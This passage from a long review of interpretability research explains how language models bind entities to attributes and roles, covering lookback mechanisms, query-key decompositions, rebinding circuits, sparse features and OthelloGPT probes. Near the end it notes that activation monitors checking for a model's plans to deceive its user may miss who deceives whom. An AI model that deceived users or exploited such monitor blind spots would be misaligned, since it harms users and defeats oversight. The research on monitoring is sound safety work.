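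| All three routes | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, one exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper compares its average of 0.95 with 0.44 for "the prevailing view" that models retrieve by position. This somewhat overstates the new account's advantage, because the 0.44 is for a version in which position picks out one group exactly. Letting position pick out a group only approximately raises the average to about 0.76 without any other route, which is more than half of the improvement. The lexical and reflexive routes still make a clear difference, and removing either one lowers the scores where the earlier tests predict.

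The formula describes averages over 150 interventions for each combination, so it is less informative about any single prompt. It also omits some observed interactions between the routes. For example, the lexical route has a stronger effect when it points to an item near the positional route's item, and a weaker effect when it points to one near the reflexive route's item. In ordinary text, all three routes point to the same item. In tests where the positional route pointed to the same item as the lexical or reflexive route, the model consistently chose that item.

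Adding about 10,000 tokens of neutral sentences between the groups weakened lexical retrieval and almost eliminated positional information for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this might explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

### Pointers and addresses

One retrieval can also supply the query for another. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied mainly Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The model read stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then answered a question about what one of them believes a container holds. They describe its method as a series of lookbacks. In a lookback, the model copies one piece of information to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token is the address, which is stored beside the information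 to be retrieved, called the payload. The copy at the later token is the pointer. An attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key, and when these match it copies the payload.

The copies only need to have a high inner product after the head's query and key maps transform them. The tags on an entity and its attribute can therefore differ, as Feng and Steinhardt's formula assumes.

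For a question about a character and a container, Prakash and colleagues found two lookbacks in sequence:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors at the character and the container hold tags for their order of mention.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the vector at the drink holds copies of both tags as an address. Its payload is another tag, for the drink's own place in the order.
3. At the last token, pointers to the character and container retrieve the drink's order tag, which stays there from layer 34 to layer 52.
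4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses that tag as a new pointer and retrieves the drink itself.

Patching the last token's vector can show whether it holds the order tag or the drink itself. In one story, Bob pours beer, then Carla pours coffee, and the question is about Carla's drink. In a second story, Carla comes first and pours tea. After layer 56, copying the last token's vector from the second story into the first made the model answer "tea", so the vector contained the drink. Between layers 34 and 52, the same copying made the model answer "beer". Beer is the wrong answer to both prompts, but a pointer to "the first drink" would retrieve it from the first story.

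With only two characters, order of mention is enough to identify a drink, so this result doesn't conflict with position being a weak cue in long lists. Lookbacks can use any information that makes a pointer match an address, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues present their three routes as kinds of pointer.

A third lookback may handle sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". Prakash and colleagues changed whether one character could see the other, and looked for vectors that changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. Patching the sentence about visibility worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither patch worked alone, but patching both sets of tokens did. They infer that the information has split into an address and a pointer, which no longer match if only one is replaced.

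This is weaker evidence than the beer experiment. Everything that differs between the two prompts lies in those two sets of tokens, so patching both should work whatever the mechanism. The separate patches could also have failed because the model moves the information gradually over several layers. Either way, searching one location at a time (sense (d)) would find nothing in these layers.

### Queries and keys inside a head

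These experiments patch whole vectors or small parts of the residual stream. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looked at which parts of a head's queries and keys produce the match. They collected queries q together with keys k⁺ that match them in some respect, such as order, and keys k⁻ that don't. They then calculated

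ΔC = E[q k⁺ᵀ] − E[q k⁻ᵀ]

where E is the average over many examples. Each term is a table of how strongly every query coordinate goes with every key coordinate. Subtraction removes whatever is the same in both cases.

Suppose that queries and keys have two coordinates each. The first is a tag, either 1 or −1, and the second holds unrelated content, whose average product is 0.4 for both matching and non-matching pairs. If the coordinates are otherwise uncorrelated, the matching pairs give [[1, 0], [0, 0.4]] and the others give [[−1, 0], [0, 0.4]]. The difference, ΔC, is [[2, 0], [0, 0]], which contains only the tag. In a real head, the tag won't usually line up with one coordinate, but a singular value decomposition of ΔC finds the directions that carry it. The result resembles the matrix H that Feng and colleagues estimated for binding tags, but H comes from the effect of edits on the model's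 answers, whereas ΔC comes directly from one head's queries and keys.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on single attention heads that they had trained on artificial data with known tags. The method recovered the number of dimensions of each tag when the head had room for all the tags. When it didn't, the head packed the tags into overlapping directions, and the method no longer separated them correctly.

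They then gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passages with nine items in nine boxes, followed by questions like the one about the jam. Nine heads attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. In these heads, order of mention usually occupied two or three dimensions, and the identity of the queried item occupied nine or ten. The result for item identity means that the key at "Z" includes information about "jam", so the box's own token carries part of the binding (sense (d)).

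Order might need more than one dimension because attention could not select a middle item using only one. If each query and key had a single number for order, their score would be the product of the two, so a positive query would always score highest with the largest key and a negative query with the smallest. With two numbers, the tags can lie on an arc, such as (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). A query equal to the middle tag then scores about 1 with its own key and 0.71 with each neighbour. But if 20 tags are spread evenly over the same quarter circle, a query's score with its own key is less than half a percent higher than its score with a neighbouring key. The arc is only an illustration, but similar crowding would make nearby positions in long lists hard to tell apart.

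To test whether the heads used these subspaces, Lee and colleagues swapped parts of the keys between the correct box and another box. Swapping either the order part or the lexical part moved some attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. This is causal evidence of localisation by subspace (sense c) inside particular heads (sense e), but not of localisation by neuron (sense a).

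The inner product also lets researchers divide each attention score into contributions from order, lexical identity and everything else. In the researchers' example, part of the score remained unexplained. The order part also gave some weight to a wrong box, which a reader could easily miss when looking only at the final attention weights.

When the score is divided this way, removing one route may change little. Suppose the correct box among nine gets 2 points from order and 3 from lexical identity, and the other boxes get none. After exponentiation, the correct box receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 8), or 95% of the attention. It receives 72% without order and 48% without lexical identity, still far more than any other box. A researcher who measures only whether the model picks the right box would see no effect from removing either route alone, and might conclude that neither matters. The correct box falls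 to chance only when both are removed. The same can happen when the contributions come from separate heads.

### A circuit for swapped boxes

If a few heads do most of the retrieval, the model should be able to answer using only those heads. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, tested this on a harder question. The model reads that Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. It is then told to swap the contents of R and S, and asked what Box R contains. The model could update both bindings as soon as it reads about the swap, or it could keep the original bindings and account for the swap only when asked about a box.

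The patching results favour the second possibility. Information about the sock goes directly from its original mention to the last token, while information about the boxes passes through the sentence about the swap. Patching the full stop after that sentence affected only the answer for the box in the question. Patching the last token had a stronger effect, consistent across all three boxes. The model therefore seems to link Box R to Box S's tag, then retrieve the item with that tag from where it first appeared. This fits the earlier finding that probes could not recover the contents of every box from the final token.

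To find the heads responsible, Oh and Demberg worked backwards from the answer, selecting at each stage the heads whose replacement most reduced the probability of the right object. They then dropped heads that contributed little, which left 38 of the 672 heads in Gemma-2-9B. When the outputs of all other heads were replaced with their averages, the model ranked the right object first in 89% of cases, compared with 100% for the whole model. Keeping random sets of 38 heads instead gave 34%, about the rate expected from guessing among three objects. In three other models, sets of 40 to 83 heads gave 71% to 91%.

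This is good evidence that a small part of the model is enough for most of the task (sense (e)). But accuracy doesn't reflect all of the loss. In the score that determines the model's output, the right object's average lead over the others fell from 8.87 to 2.76. The circuit also leaves out how the tags are written, because the final selection in Gemma-2-9B removed all the heads the search had found that might write each box's tag. The researchers suggest that the tags were already in the residual stream, which their procedure left in place. They also warn that the circuit may omit backup heads, so it is sufficient but not necessarily complete.

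One group of attention heads selects a location instead of carrying the object's identity. When Oh and Demberg replaced these heads' attention weights with those from a prompt with different box positions, the model's score for the object at the new position rose by 6.79. When the other prompt had the same positions but different objects, the score for that prompt's object rose by only 0.26.

The researchers then edited the tags in the queries and keys of these heads, using average differences as Feng and Steinhardt had. If the heads match tags, changing the query's tag should redirect attention to another box and its object, and so should exchanging the tags in the keys. Changing the query and the original item's keys together should restore the match. The table shows the change in the logarithm of the ratio between attention to the other pair and attention to the original pair:

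| Model | Query edited | Keys edited | Both edited | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | −0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Gemma-2-9B behaves as tag matching predicts. Oh and Demberg see a weaker version of the same pattern in Gemma-3-12B, but the evidence is thin. Editing the query changed which pair received the most attention in only 4% of cases, compared with 8% for an edit in a random direction. In the Llama models, editing the keys worked but editing the query had little effect, and editing both did not restore the original attention. The researchers conclude that Llama models carry the binding mainly in their keys.

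That can't be the whole explanation, because every attention score depends on a query as well as a key. If the query contained nothing about which box the question named, editing the keys could not reliably redirect attention from that box to another. The Llama queries probably carry this information in a form that the edit failed to capture. Oh and Demberg acknowledge that average differences can miss information that is nonlinear or spread over several subspaces.

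A token can receive attention without affecting the answer. In Gemma-2-9B, editing only the keys at the box names moved attention almost as much as editing all the keys, but barely changed the model's preference between the objects. Editing only the keys at the objects changed both attention and preference.

### How binding develops in training

All these models had already finished training. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 12 layers and 8 heads per layer from scratch and examined it during training. The model read 17-line programs, made of lines such as b=8, q=b and z=q, and had to give the value of one variable. Finding z takes three steps, from z to q to b to 8. The chains leading to the answer had one to four steps, and the programs also contained other chains as distractions.

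Learning went through three phases:

1. Up to step 800, the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time.
2. From step 1,200 to step 14,000, accuracy was around 56%. The model mostly gave the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This often worked because long chains tended to start near the top.
3. From step 34,000 to step 105,400, accuracy rose to over 99.9%, whatever line the answer was on and however long the chain.

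In the trained model, the number usually moves along the chain. In patching experiments, it appeared first at the "8", then at later lines that refer back to it, then at the variable in the question. A few heads in layers 6 to 9 carry out most of these steps, and three heads in layer 11 move the number to the output position. One head in layer 8 takes part in two of the steps, so the model seems to reuse the same operation for both.

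The model still uses the early shortcut when the answer is on the first line, moving that number straight to the last token in its earliest layers. The general method overrides the shortcut only when the shortcut would give the wrong answer. Testing the layer 6 to 9 heads on programs with the answer on the first line could therefore miss what they do, so Wu and colleagues searched for the heads using programs with the answer on a later line. Their account of the longest chains is incomplete. In programs with four steps, patching did not trace the number past the second step, although the model answered nearly all of them correctly.

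They also looked for where the model stores the name and value in an assignment. At the right-hand side of each line, they found 10 directions that predicted the number and 26 that predicted the variable's name. Swapping in only the number set from another program had the expected effect in 92% of cases, and swapping in only the name set did so in 87%. The model therefore stores the name and value at the same token (sense (d)) but in different subspaces (sense (c)). The counts equal the number of digits and letters in the programs, so these directions may identify particular symbols, unlike order tags.

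In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) argue that varied training data is the main reason a network gives up a shortcut that often works. They trained networks to continue patterns of arbitrary tokens, such as ABA and ABB. To test whether a network had an abstract code for the roles A and B, they subtracted the average vector for one role, added the average for the other, and counted how often the network switched to the answer for the other pattern.

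The edit almost never worked with 200 training examples and always worked with 100,000. It failed with a vocabulary of 50 tokens but worked almost every time with 500 or more. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, it worked in 5% of cases when there were two patterns and 95% when there were ten. These figures are from the point when each network had learned the task. Networks with small vocabularies did develop the abstract code if training continued long enough, much as Wu and colleagues' model moved on from its early shortcut.

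Li and Webb ran a similar test on binding. Each input listed two entities, each followed by its attribute, and then repeated one of the entities, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". At the repeated entity, Li and Webb subtracted the average vector for "first pair" and added the average for "second pair", or the reverse. They estimated these vectors on half of the entities and tested them on the rest. With varied data, the network gave the other entity's attribute every time. The success rate fell to 23% with a vocabulary of five, and to 44% when every token had been only an entity or only an attribute in training.

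Success on the held-out entities means that one pair of vectors works even for entities not used to estimate them, as an additive tag would. These entities were presumably not new to the network, so the result doesn't test whether it can bind unfamiliar words. The edit also changes only the tag in the question, so it doesn't establish that the network matches this tag to one on the attribute. Feng and Steinhardt's double swap tested that more directly.

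In this small transformer, two heads in the first layer read the tag of the queried entity, but fetching the attribute involves heads spread over several later layers. Whether retrieval is localised by component (sense (e)) therefore depends on the step.

Binding may not require attention. Li and Webb obtained the same 100% success rate with a multi-layer perceptron, which has no attention heads. On the pattern task, the edit still worked in at least 90% of cases on average after they changed the transformer in several ways, such as making queries, keys and values identical. They conclude that data matters more than architecture, although the transformer learned in about half as many steps as the perceptron.

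The perceptron's success is weaker evidence for a tag than the transformer's. The perceptron has no separate vector for the queried entity, so the researchers had to edit its entire hidden state. Because there were only two pairs, that edit might just switch the network from giving the first attribute to giving the second. Li and Webb say it is still an open question how a perceptron implements such mechanisms.

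## Whether single neurons or sparse features carry bindings

The evidence from binding tags, attention heads and tensor product fits concerns directions, subspaces, tokens and components, and does not trace any binding to a single neuron (sense (a)). The best evidence for single-neuron codes comes from smaller networks that had to hold several items at once. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, trained a recurrent network to hold several words over the same units. Some units came to respond to only one letter or one word, and there were more such units when the network had to hold more words.

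### Selective units and the superposition catastrophe

Their explanation is that overlapping patterns become ambiguous when a network adds them together. Suppose a network with four units represents cats as (1, 1, 0, 0), dogs as (0, 0, 1, 1), birds as (1, 0, 1, 0) and fish as (0, 1, 0, 1). Cats and dogs together give (1, 1, 1, 1), but so do birds and fish. Bowers and his co-authors call this the superposition catastrophe, a term from von der Malsburg. If each animal has its own unit, the two pairs activate different units and the ambiguity disappears.

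*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a different kind of superposition, which lets a network have more features than neurons. It is a proposed explanation for neurons that respond to several features, the opposite of the units that Bowers and his co-authors found.

In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (2015), the same researchers asked whether selective units help a network with words it has never seen. Each word had a first consonant, a vowel and a final consonant, with ten options for each, giving 1,000 possible words. A recurrent network with 200 hidden units learned to recall either single words or lists of up to nine words in order. They measured a unit's selectivity for a letter as its lowest activation on any word with that letter minus its highest activation on any word without it. The table counts units that scored above 0.5.

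| Training | Vocabulary | Recall of new words | Selective units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 30 | 81% | 0 |
| Single words | 300 | 100% | 0 |
| Lists | 30 | very poor | 0 |
| Lists | 300 | almost as good as for familiar words | 14 |

With only 30 words, the network can resolve an ambiguous blend by favouring familiar words, but this leads to errors on new ones. With 300 words, too many familiar combinations fit the same blend. Bowers and colleagues argue that the network then has to develop units for individual letters, which also lets it recall new words. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the result, because a network with only ten hidden units needed 10 million trials to learn single words but still developed no selective units. Models from earlier studies also fitted the pattern. One that failed on new letters had no units with selectivity above 0.5, and two that could recall new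 syllables had 12 and 18.

The researchers then switched off the selective units one at a time. Switching off a unit selective for a particular letter made the network fail on an average of 25% of the words with that letter and almost none of the others. But a unit's selectivity predicted its importance poorly. Switching off a unit with a selectivity of 0.99 for "i" had no effect, while switching off one with a selectivity of 0.42 made the network fail on every word with "i". The network also still worked without its only selective unit for "x", so it probably had a distributed record of that letter as well.

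These units detect letters, but it is less clear that they carry bindings. Each consonant could occur in only one position within a word, so a unit for "k" and a unit for "k as first letter" would behave identically. The network also had to remember the order of words in a list, but it had only 200 hidden units, too few for each of the 270 combinations of 30 letters and nine list positions to have its own. It must therefore have represented at least some of the order information in another way. The single-unit recordings don't show how, because the researchers presented only one word at a time when making them.

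The argument from ambiguity also supports separate directions (sense (b)), but not necessarily separate neurons. In the example with four animals, the sum is ambiguous because the patterns aren't linearly independent (cats + dogs = birds + fish). A layer of 200 units can hold 30 linearly independent letter patterns, and a linear readout could recover every letter from their sum even if every unit took part in every pattern. A TPR uses the same principle for filler-role pairs, so the results don't conflict with the good TPR fits for recurrent networks.

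The networks used individual units even though other directions would have worked, possibly because each hidden unit passes its own input through a nonlinear function, which makes the directions of single units special. Bowers and colleagues accept that distributed codes might succeed under other conditions. They note that some models of memory avoid the ambiguity by activating only one item at a time. A transformer can do something similar by keeping each item at its own token, so selective neurons may be less necessary.

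### What a sparse feature would have to represent

In language models, researchers now mostly look for selective directions instead of selective neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. To carry the binding of "cats" to the subject role, a feature would have to be active when cats are the subject, but inactive when cats are the object or dogs are the subject. Neither a feature for "cats" nor one for "the subject is an animal" meets this condition.

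The small product code from the probing example shows why plain features are not enough. Let cats = 1, dogs = −1, subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1). Then "cats chase dogs", without the verb, is (1, 1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 2), and "dogs chase cats" is (−1, −1) + (1, −1) = (0, −2). Averaged over both roles, the vector for cats is (1, 0) and the vector for dogs is (−1, 0). A dictionary with only these two features would turn both sentences into (1, 0) + (−1, 0) = (0, 0). Adding features for the average subject and object wouldn't help, because both averages are zero. A dictionary with one feature for each word-role pair can reproduce both sentences exactly, using two features for each sentence.

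An SAE with enough features should therefore tend to learn features for word-role pairs, because one such feature can account for a whole term of the sum. If a pair is rare or the dictionary has too few features, the SAE may learn only the part that a word's vectors share across roles.

Olah points out that when each pair has its own feature (a local code), a later neuron can select any set of pairs with a simple weighted sum. It could respond to black circles and white triangles, for example, but not to black triangles or white circles. The drawback, as with any set of atomic pairs, is that nothing connects cats-as-subject with cats-as-object.

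Wattenberg and Viégas argue that if a network binds by outer products, m concepts can produce m² potential features, so 1,000 concepts could produce a million. Many of these combinations would be too rare for an SAE to find. In their example, "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough to have a feature in the SAE's dictionary even if "inspiring architecture" is not. They call such missing features "dark matter".

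Something similar happens when a network binds by adding a transformed vector. Suppose the hidden state at a token is x + Ay, where x is the content of that token, y is the content of the previous token, and A is a fixed matrix. A concept represented by the vector v is then represented by Av when it comes from the previous token. An SAE would probably list this "echo feature" separately from v, with nothing to indicate that both represent the same concept.

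Existing dictionaries contain hints of such duplication. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a 2023 SAE that had separate features for prepositions in scientific contexts and in discussions of poetry, but no general feature for English prepositions. This is weak evidence for binding, because the preposition fills the same role in both contexts. Wattenberg and Viégas call their arguments conjectural and suggest a better test, which is to look for one linear transformation that matches up many of the duplicates. In a TPR with independent roles, a single matrix turns f ⊗ subject into f ⊗ object for every filler f. If the pair features were atomic, there would be no reason to expect such a matrix.

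Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may have difficulty learning features for binding IDs. These tags only have to differ enough between pairs, so they need not fall into recurring groups that an SAE could learn. Later evidence suggests that the tags often follow order of mention, in which case an SAE could learn a feature for "first in the list". But that feature would represent only half of a binding, because the matching tag is at another token.

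### Neurons, features and trained subspaces compared

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares these units of analysis on the same tasks. It includes a test of how well a method finds the part of a hidden state that carries a given variable. The variable closest to binding is the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice science question. This position works like the order tags described earlier, because the model can use it as a pointer to an option and then retrieve that option's letter.

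To test a method, the researchers copy the features it selects from one prompt into another. Suppose the two prompts use different letters, and the correct answer is the third option in the first prompt and the first option in the second. If the features carry only position, the model should now answer the second prompt with the letter of its third option. The table shows the percentage of swaps that gave the predicted result, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

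| What the method swaps | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A trained subspace | 76 (88) | 74 (84) |
| Selected neurons | 63 (80) | 69 (82) |
| Selected principal components | 64 (81) | 72 (83) |
| Selected SAE features | 54 (70) | 55 (67) |

The trained subspaces came from distributed alignment search, which fits its directions to the swaps. The other methods could only select from a fixed set of neurons, components or features. This gives distributed alignment search an advantage, but doesn't explain why SAE features did worse than neurons. Mueller and colleagues used ready-made public SAEs, which may not have had suitable features for the task.

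SAE features also did worse than neurons when the variable was the answer letter itself rather than a pointer. At the best layer, they scored 89% in Gemma, compared with 99% for neurons, and 94% in Llama, compared with 100%. Trained subspaces weren't always best. For the variable that records whether to carry a one in two-digit addition, they scored 35% at Gemma's best layer, compared with 43% or 44% for the other three methods.

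The method can select any number of neurons, so the good results for neurons are not evidence that one neuron carries the pointer (sense (a)). At the best layer in Llama, neurons did almost as well as the trained subspace, so the pointer may be fairly easy to isolate there without a change of basis. Overall, the comparison favours localisation by subspace (sense (c)) over localisation by single features (sense (b)), at least for features from these SAEs.

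*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from later entries to the benchmark that use nonlinear functions to define their features. If a variable is easy to isolate only after a nonlinear transformation, it may not occupy a subspace of the original activations. But flexible methods can overfit to a particular set of prompts, so higher scores don't necessarily mean a more accurate picture of how the model encodes the variable.

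Subspaces can also be found without naming a variable in advance. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides the whole space into subspaces of several dimensions each, using only the distances between neighbouring activations. Most of these subspaces seem interpretable, but the division is still too coarse. A subspace for everything that can be a subject would avoid some of the drawbacks of a dictionary of pairs, because it would preserve the relation between cats-as-subject and dogs-as-subject.

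### Squares and colours in Othello

Pair features can also have a shared structure that researchers can see only by looking at many of them together. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for this structure in OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from 20 million game transcripts. The model never received a picture of the board, but earlier researchers had found that linear probes could read the board from its activations. Each of the 64 squares has one of three states, which Lee and colleagues loosely call colours: empty, occupied by a piece of the player about to move, or occupied by an opponent's piece. This gives 192 probe directions, one for each combination of square and colour.

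A list of 192 directions has the same drawback as a dictionary of pair features, since nothing relates "D4 is mine" to "D5 is mine". Lee and colleagues therefore trained a factored probe with three parts:

- a vector r for each square, which is the role
- a vector f for each colour, which is the filler
- a linear map from the hidden state to a binding matrix B

The probe scores each combination as rᵀBf and predicts the highest-scoring colour for each square. It must use the same three colour vectors for every square.

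If the square vectors have 64 coordinates, each square can have a coordinate to itself, and the factored probe can reproduce any set of linear probes. Fitting a TPR with very long filler and role vectors has the same problem. Lee and colleagues therefore concentrate on a compressed probe, with 52 coordinates per square and two per colour. Two are enough for three colours because adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change which is highest. The compressed probe was 99% accurate, the same as the linear probes, with 56,582 parameters compared with 98,304. The directions implied by a similar probe, with 56 coordinates per square, also closely matched the separately trained linear probes.

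Lee and colleagues tested whether any compression would work as well as their factored probe. Singular value decomposition, a general method for approximating a matrix with fewer dimensions, reached only 85% accuracy with the same number of parameters, and needed about 50% more to reach 99%. This comparison is less decisive than it looks because, at equal size, singular value decomposition used 80 dimensions, while the factored probe's binding matrix has 52 × 2 = 104. The factored probe was also trained to predict colours, whereas singular value decomposition only approximates the original probe directions.

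Lee and colleagues changed OthelloGPT's record of the board to test whether the model uses these directions. To change a square's colour, they replaced the product of the square vector and the old colour vector with the product for the new colour, then translated the difference back into the hidden state. They made the edit at every layer at the most recent move, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Errors were close to zero, even when they changed several squares at once. The edits show that the model uses this information, but they don't favour the factored account, because adding the ordinary linear probe directions worked about as well. They also tried a range of edit strengths on each test position, so the results don't show that one fixed strength would always work.

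Lee and colleagues assigned an independent random vector to each of the 192 square-colour combinations and represented each board as the sum of its 64 vectors. A factored probe trained on this code was also 99% accurate, even though the code consists of atomic pair features and has no systematic structure. The probe's high accuracy on OthelloGPT is therefore not evidence that the model combines squares and colours systematically.

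The square vectors provide the main evidence for shared structure. In the probe trained on OthelloGPT, about 60% of each square vector's nearest neighbours were vectors for squares touching its own on the board. Distances along rows and columns explained 54% of the variance in similarity between square vectors, compared with 24% for the random code on the same boards and 3% for a probe trained on OthelloGPT's activations for boards with random colours. The random code's 24% means that part of the pattern comes from which boards occur in real games, but the rest seems to come from OthelloGPT.

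This is evidence against a purely atomic code, in which neighbouring squares would not be expected to have similar vectors. It is less direct evidence that colours combine with squares in the same way on every square. A more direct test would be to withhold some square-colour pairs when fitting the probe, as McCoy and colleagues did with letters and positions.

OthelloGPT holds the whole board at the latest move's token, so these 64 bindings are localised by token (sense (d)) and, if the probes are right, by direction (sense (b)). The method doesn't tie them to individual neurons. Lee and colleagues claim that 192 apparently separate directions can have a common structure. They don't claim that the model calculates tensor products or has separate subspaces for squares and colours. They also ask whether some SAE features are products of the same kind. Researchers can't yet use the method to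 test this on an arbitrary dictionary, because they have to know in advance which parts to look for.

### Roles in the verbalizable workspace

The verbalizable workspace, where probes had trouble finding roles, is a way of reading a model's activations as a list of active concepts. Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in July 2026. Dawlah and colleagues describe it as approximating a hidden state with a sum of a few directions, each tied to one token in the vocabulary. It is therefore similar to an SAE with one feature per vocabulary token. The workspace accounts for only 6–7% of the variance in activations, but editing it can change which concept a model uses.

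Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the workspace also records how concepts relate to each other. Dawlah and colleagues tested this with pairs of people such as doctor and nurse, using sets of four sentences like these:

- The doctor treated the lawyer.
- The lawyer was treated by the doctor.
- The doctor was treated by the lawyer.
- The lawyer treated the doctor.

The doctor acts in the first two sentences and is acted on in the other two. In each case, the doctor comes first in only one of the two sentences, so word order alone can't reveal the role. The full set had 2,400 sentences per model, with three pairs of nouns and four construction types.

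Dawlah and colleagues trained linear probes to read the noun's role from the whole residual stream, from the workspace (the 16 most active directions), from everything outside the workspace, and from a random subspace the same size as the workspace. The random subspace controls for size, because even a typical small part of the residual stream would be harder to read than the whole. The table gives the range of accuracy across Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT; chance is 0.50.

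| What the probe reads | Same noun pairs as in training, at the end of the sentence | New noun pairs, at the noun |
|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 0.98–0.99 | 0.59–0.64 |
| Everything outside the workspace | 0.95–0.98 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Random subspace | 0.59–0.64 | 0.58–0.71 |
| Workspace | 0.57–0.59 | 0.51–0.52 |

The probes were near-perfect only on noun pairs from their training data. On new pairs, even probes on the full residual stream scored little better than 0.6, which is only weak evidence for a role tag that is the same for every word. The workspace did worse than the random subspace in all three models on both tests, and quadratic probes didn't close the gap.

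For new pairs at the end of the sentence, accuracy fell well below chance, to 0.28 for the full residual stream and 0.32 for the workspace. This reversal occurred with every source of activations, and Dawlah and colleagues attribute it to their probing setup, although a product code could in principle also cause one. In the small example above, a probe trained to tell the roles of cats apart would reverse the roles of dogs.

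They also removed the ten most active workspace directions and asked the model who had performed the action. To check that this didn't just erase the nouns, they asked a recall question about which person matched a professional cue. They measured the removal's effect on each question as a share of the model's original margin on that question, then calculated how much larger the effect was for the role question.

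In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the directions at the noun reduced accuracy on roles from 0.99 to 0.74, while accuracy on recall was still 0.92. The extra loss on roles was 0.275, compared with 0.006 for a random subspace, and two other versions of the workspace gave similar results. Qwen3.6-27B had almost no extra loss. Gemma-3-12B had a loss of 0.273, nearly the same as the 27B model's, but Dawlah and colleagues didn't count this as evidence of damage to binding because the two questions weren't equally difficult for that model to begin with, accuracy on recall also fell, and removing a random subspace caused a loss of 0.101. The contrast between the two Gemma models is therefore less clear than one positive result in three suggests. Gemma-3-27B-IT was also the only instruction-tuned model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of tuning from that of size.

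A steering experiment was less informative. Dawlah and colleagues pushed the activations along a direction estimated to represent a noun's role. In Gemma-3-12B, this made the model more or less likely to name that noun, depending on which way they pushed. But if the push had changed the noun's role, its effect should have depended on whether the noun was acting or acted on. Any such difference was no larger than with the direction for a person who wasn't in the sentence. This may only mean that the edits were too weak. A separate check, which tried to replace one noun with another in the workspace, failed in all three models.

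The probe results are the stronger evidence, though they cover only one kind of relation, in English, and mostly one layer per model. They suggest that a list of active concepts will often leave out who does what to whom, even when the full activations contain that information. Dawlah and colleagues are concerned with monitors that would check a model's activations for signs of deception. A model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model, so a monitor that only listed concepts could give the same warning in both cases. It would also need a way to read the bindings, such as the propositional probes that match tags across tokens.

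## How constituent surgery compares with probing, steering and activation patching

A monitor only has to read a binding. To show that a network uses the binding, a researcher has to change the activations and watch the output, and to show what form it has, the change must depend on a hypothesis about that form. Constituent surgery is an edit of this kind. It subtracts the fitted vectors of some filler-role pairs and adds those of others. In the worked example, it turns "cats chase dogs" into "dogs chase cats" as follows:

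[[4, 7], [7, 11]] − [[2, 4], [1, 2]] − [[2, 3], [6, 9]] + [[1, 2], [3, 6]] + [[4, 6], [2, 3]] = [[5, 8], [5, 9]]

McCoy and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.903 for 31 types of such edits in GPT-OSS. The table compares surgery with the three more common methods, applied to this sentence pair and to a single vector that holds the whole sentence.

| Method | What it needs | What it reads or changes | What success shows about binding | How it can mislead |
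|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Hidden states for many sentences, with their subjects as labels | Reads "cats" as the subject and changes nothing | A linear readout can recover the subject | The network may not use what the probe finds |
| Steering vector | Average hidden states for two sets of sentences | Adds one vector, whatever the sentence | The network responds to that direction | The vector may promote "cats" in every role |
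| Activation patching | A run on each sentence | Replaces the whole vector with the one for "dogs chase cats" | This vector carries the binding that decides the answer | It gives the location of the binding but not its form |
| Constituent surgery | A fitted formula, with a filler and a role for each word | Replaces two pair vectors with two others | Each pair has a vector that the network responds to | Atomic pair features can pass the same test |

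If the code is an exact tensor product representation (TPR), patching and surgery produce the same vector. Patching copies the vector from another run, so it works whatever the code's structure. Surgery builds the vector from parts, so it fails if they don't add up according to the TPR formula.

The methods also give evidence about different senses of "localised". Patching one token's vector gives evidence about tokens (sense (d)), and patching an attention head's output gives evidence about components (sense (e)). Probes, steering vectors and fitted pair vectors give evidence about directions and subspaces (senses (b) and (c)). None of these methods gives evidence about a single neuron (sense (a)) unless the researcher restricts it to one.

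### Deriving the other methods from one formula

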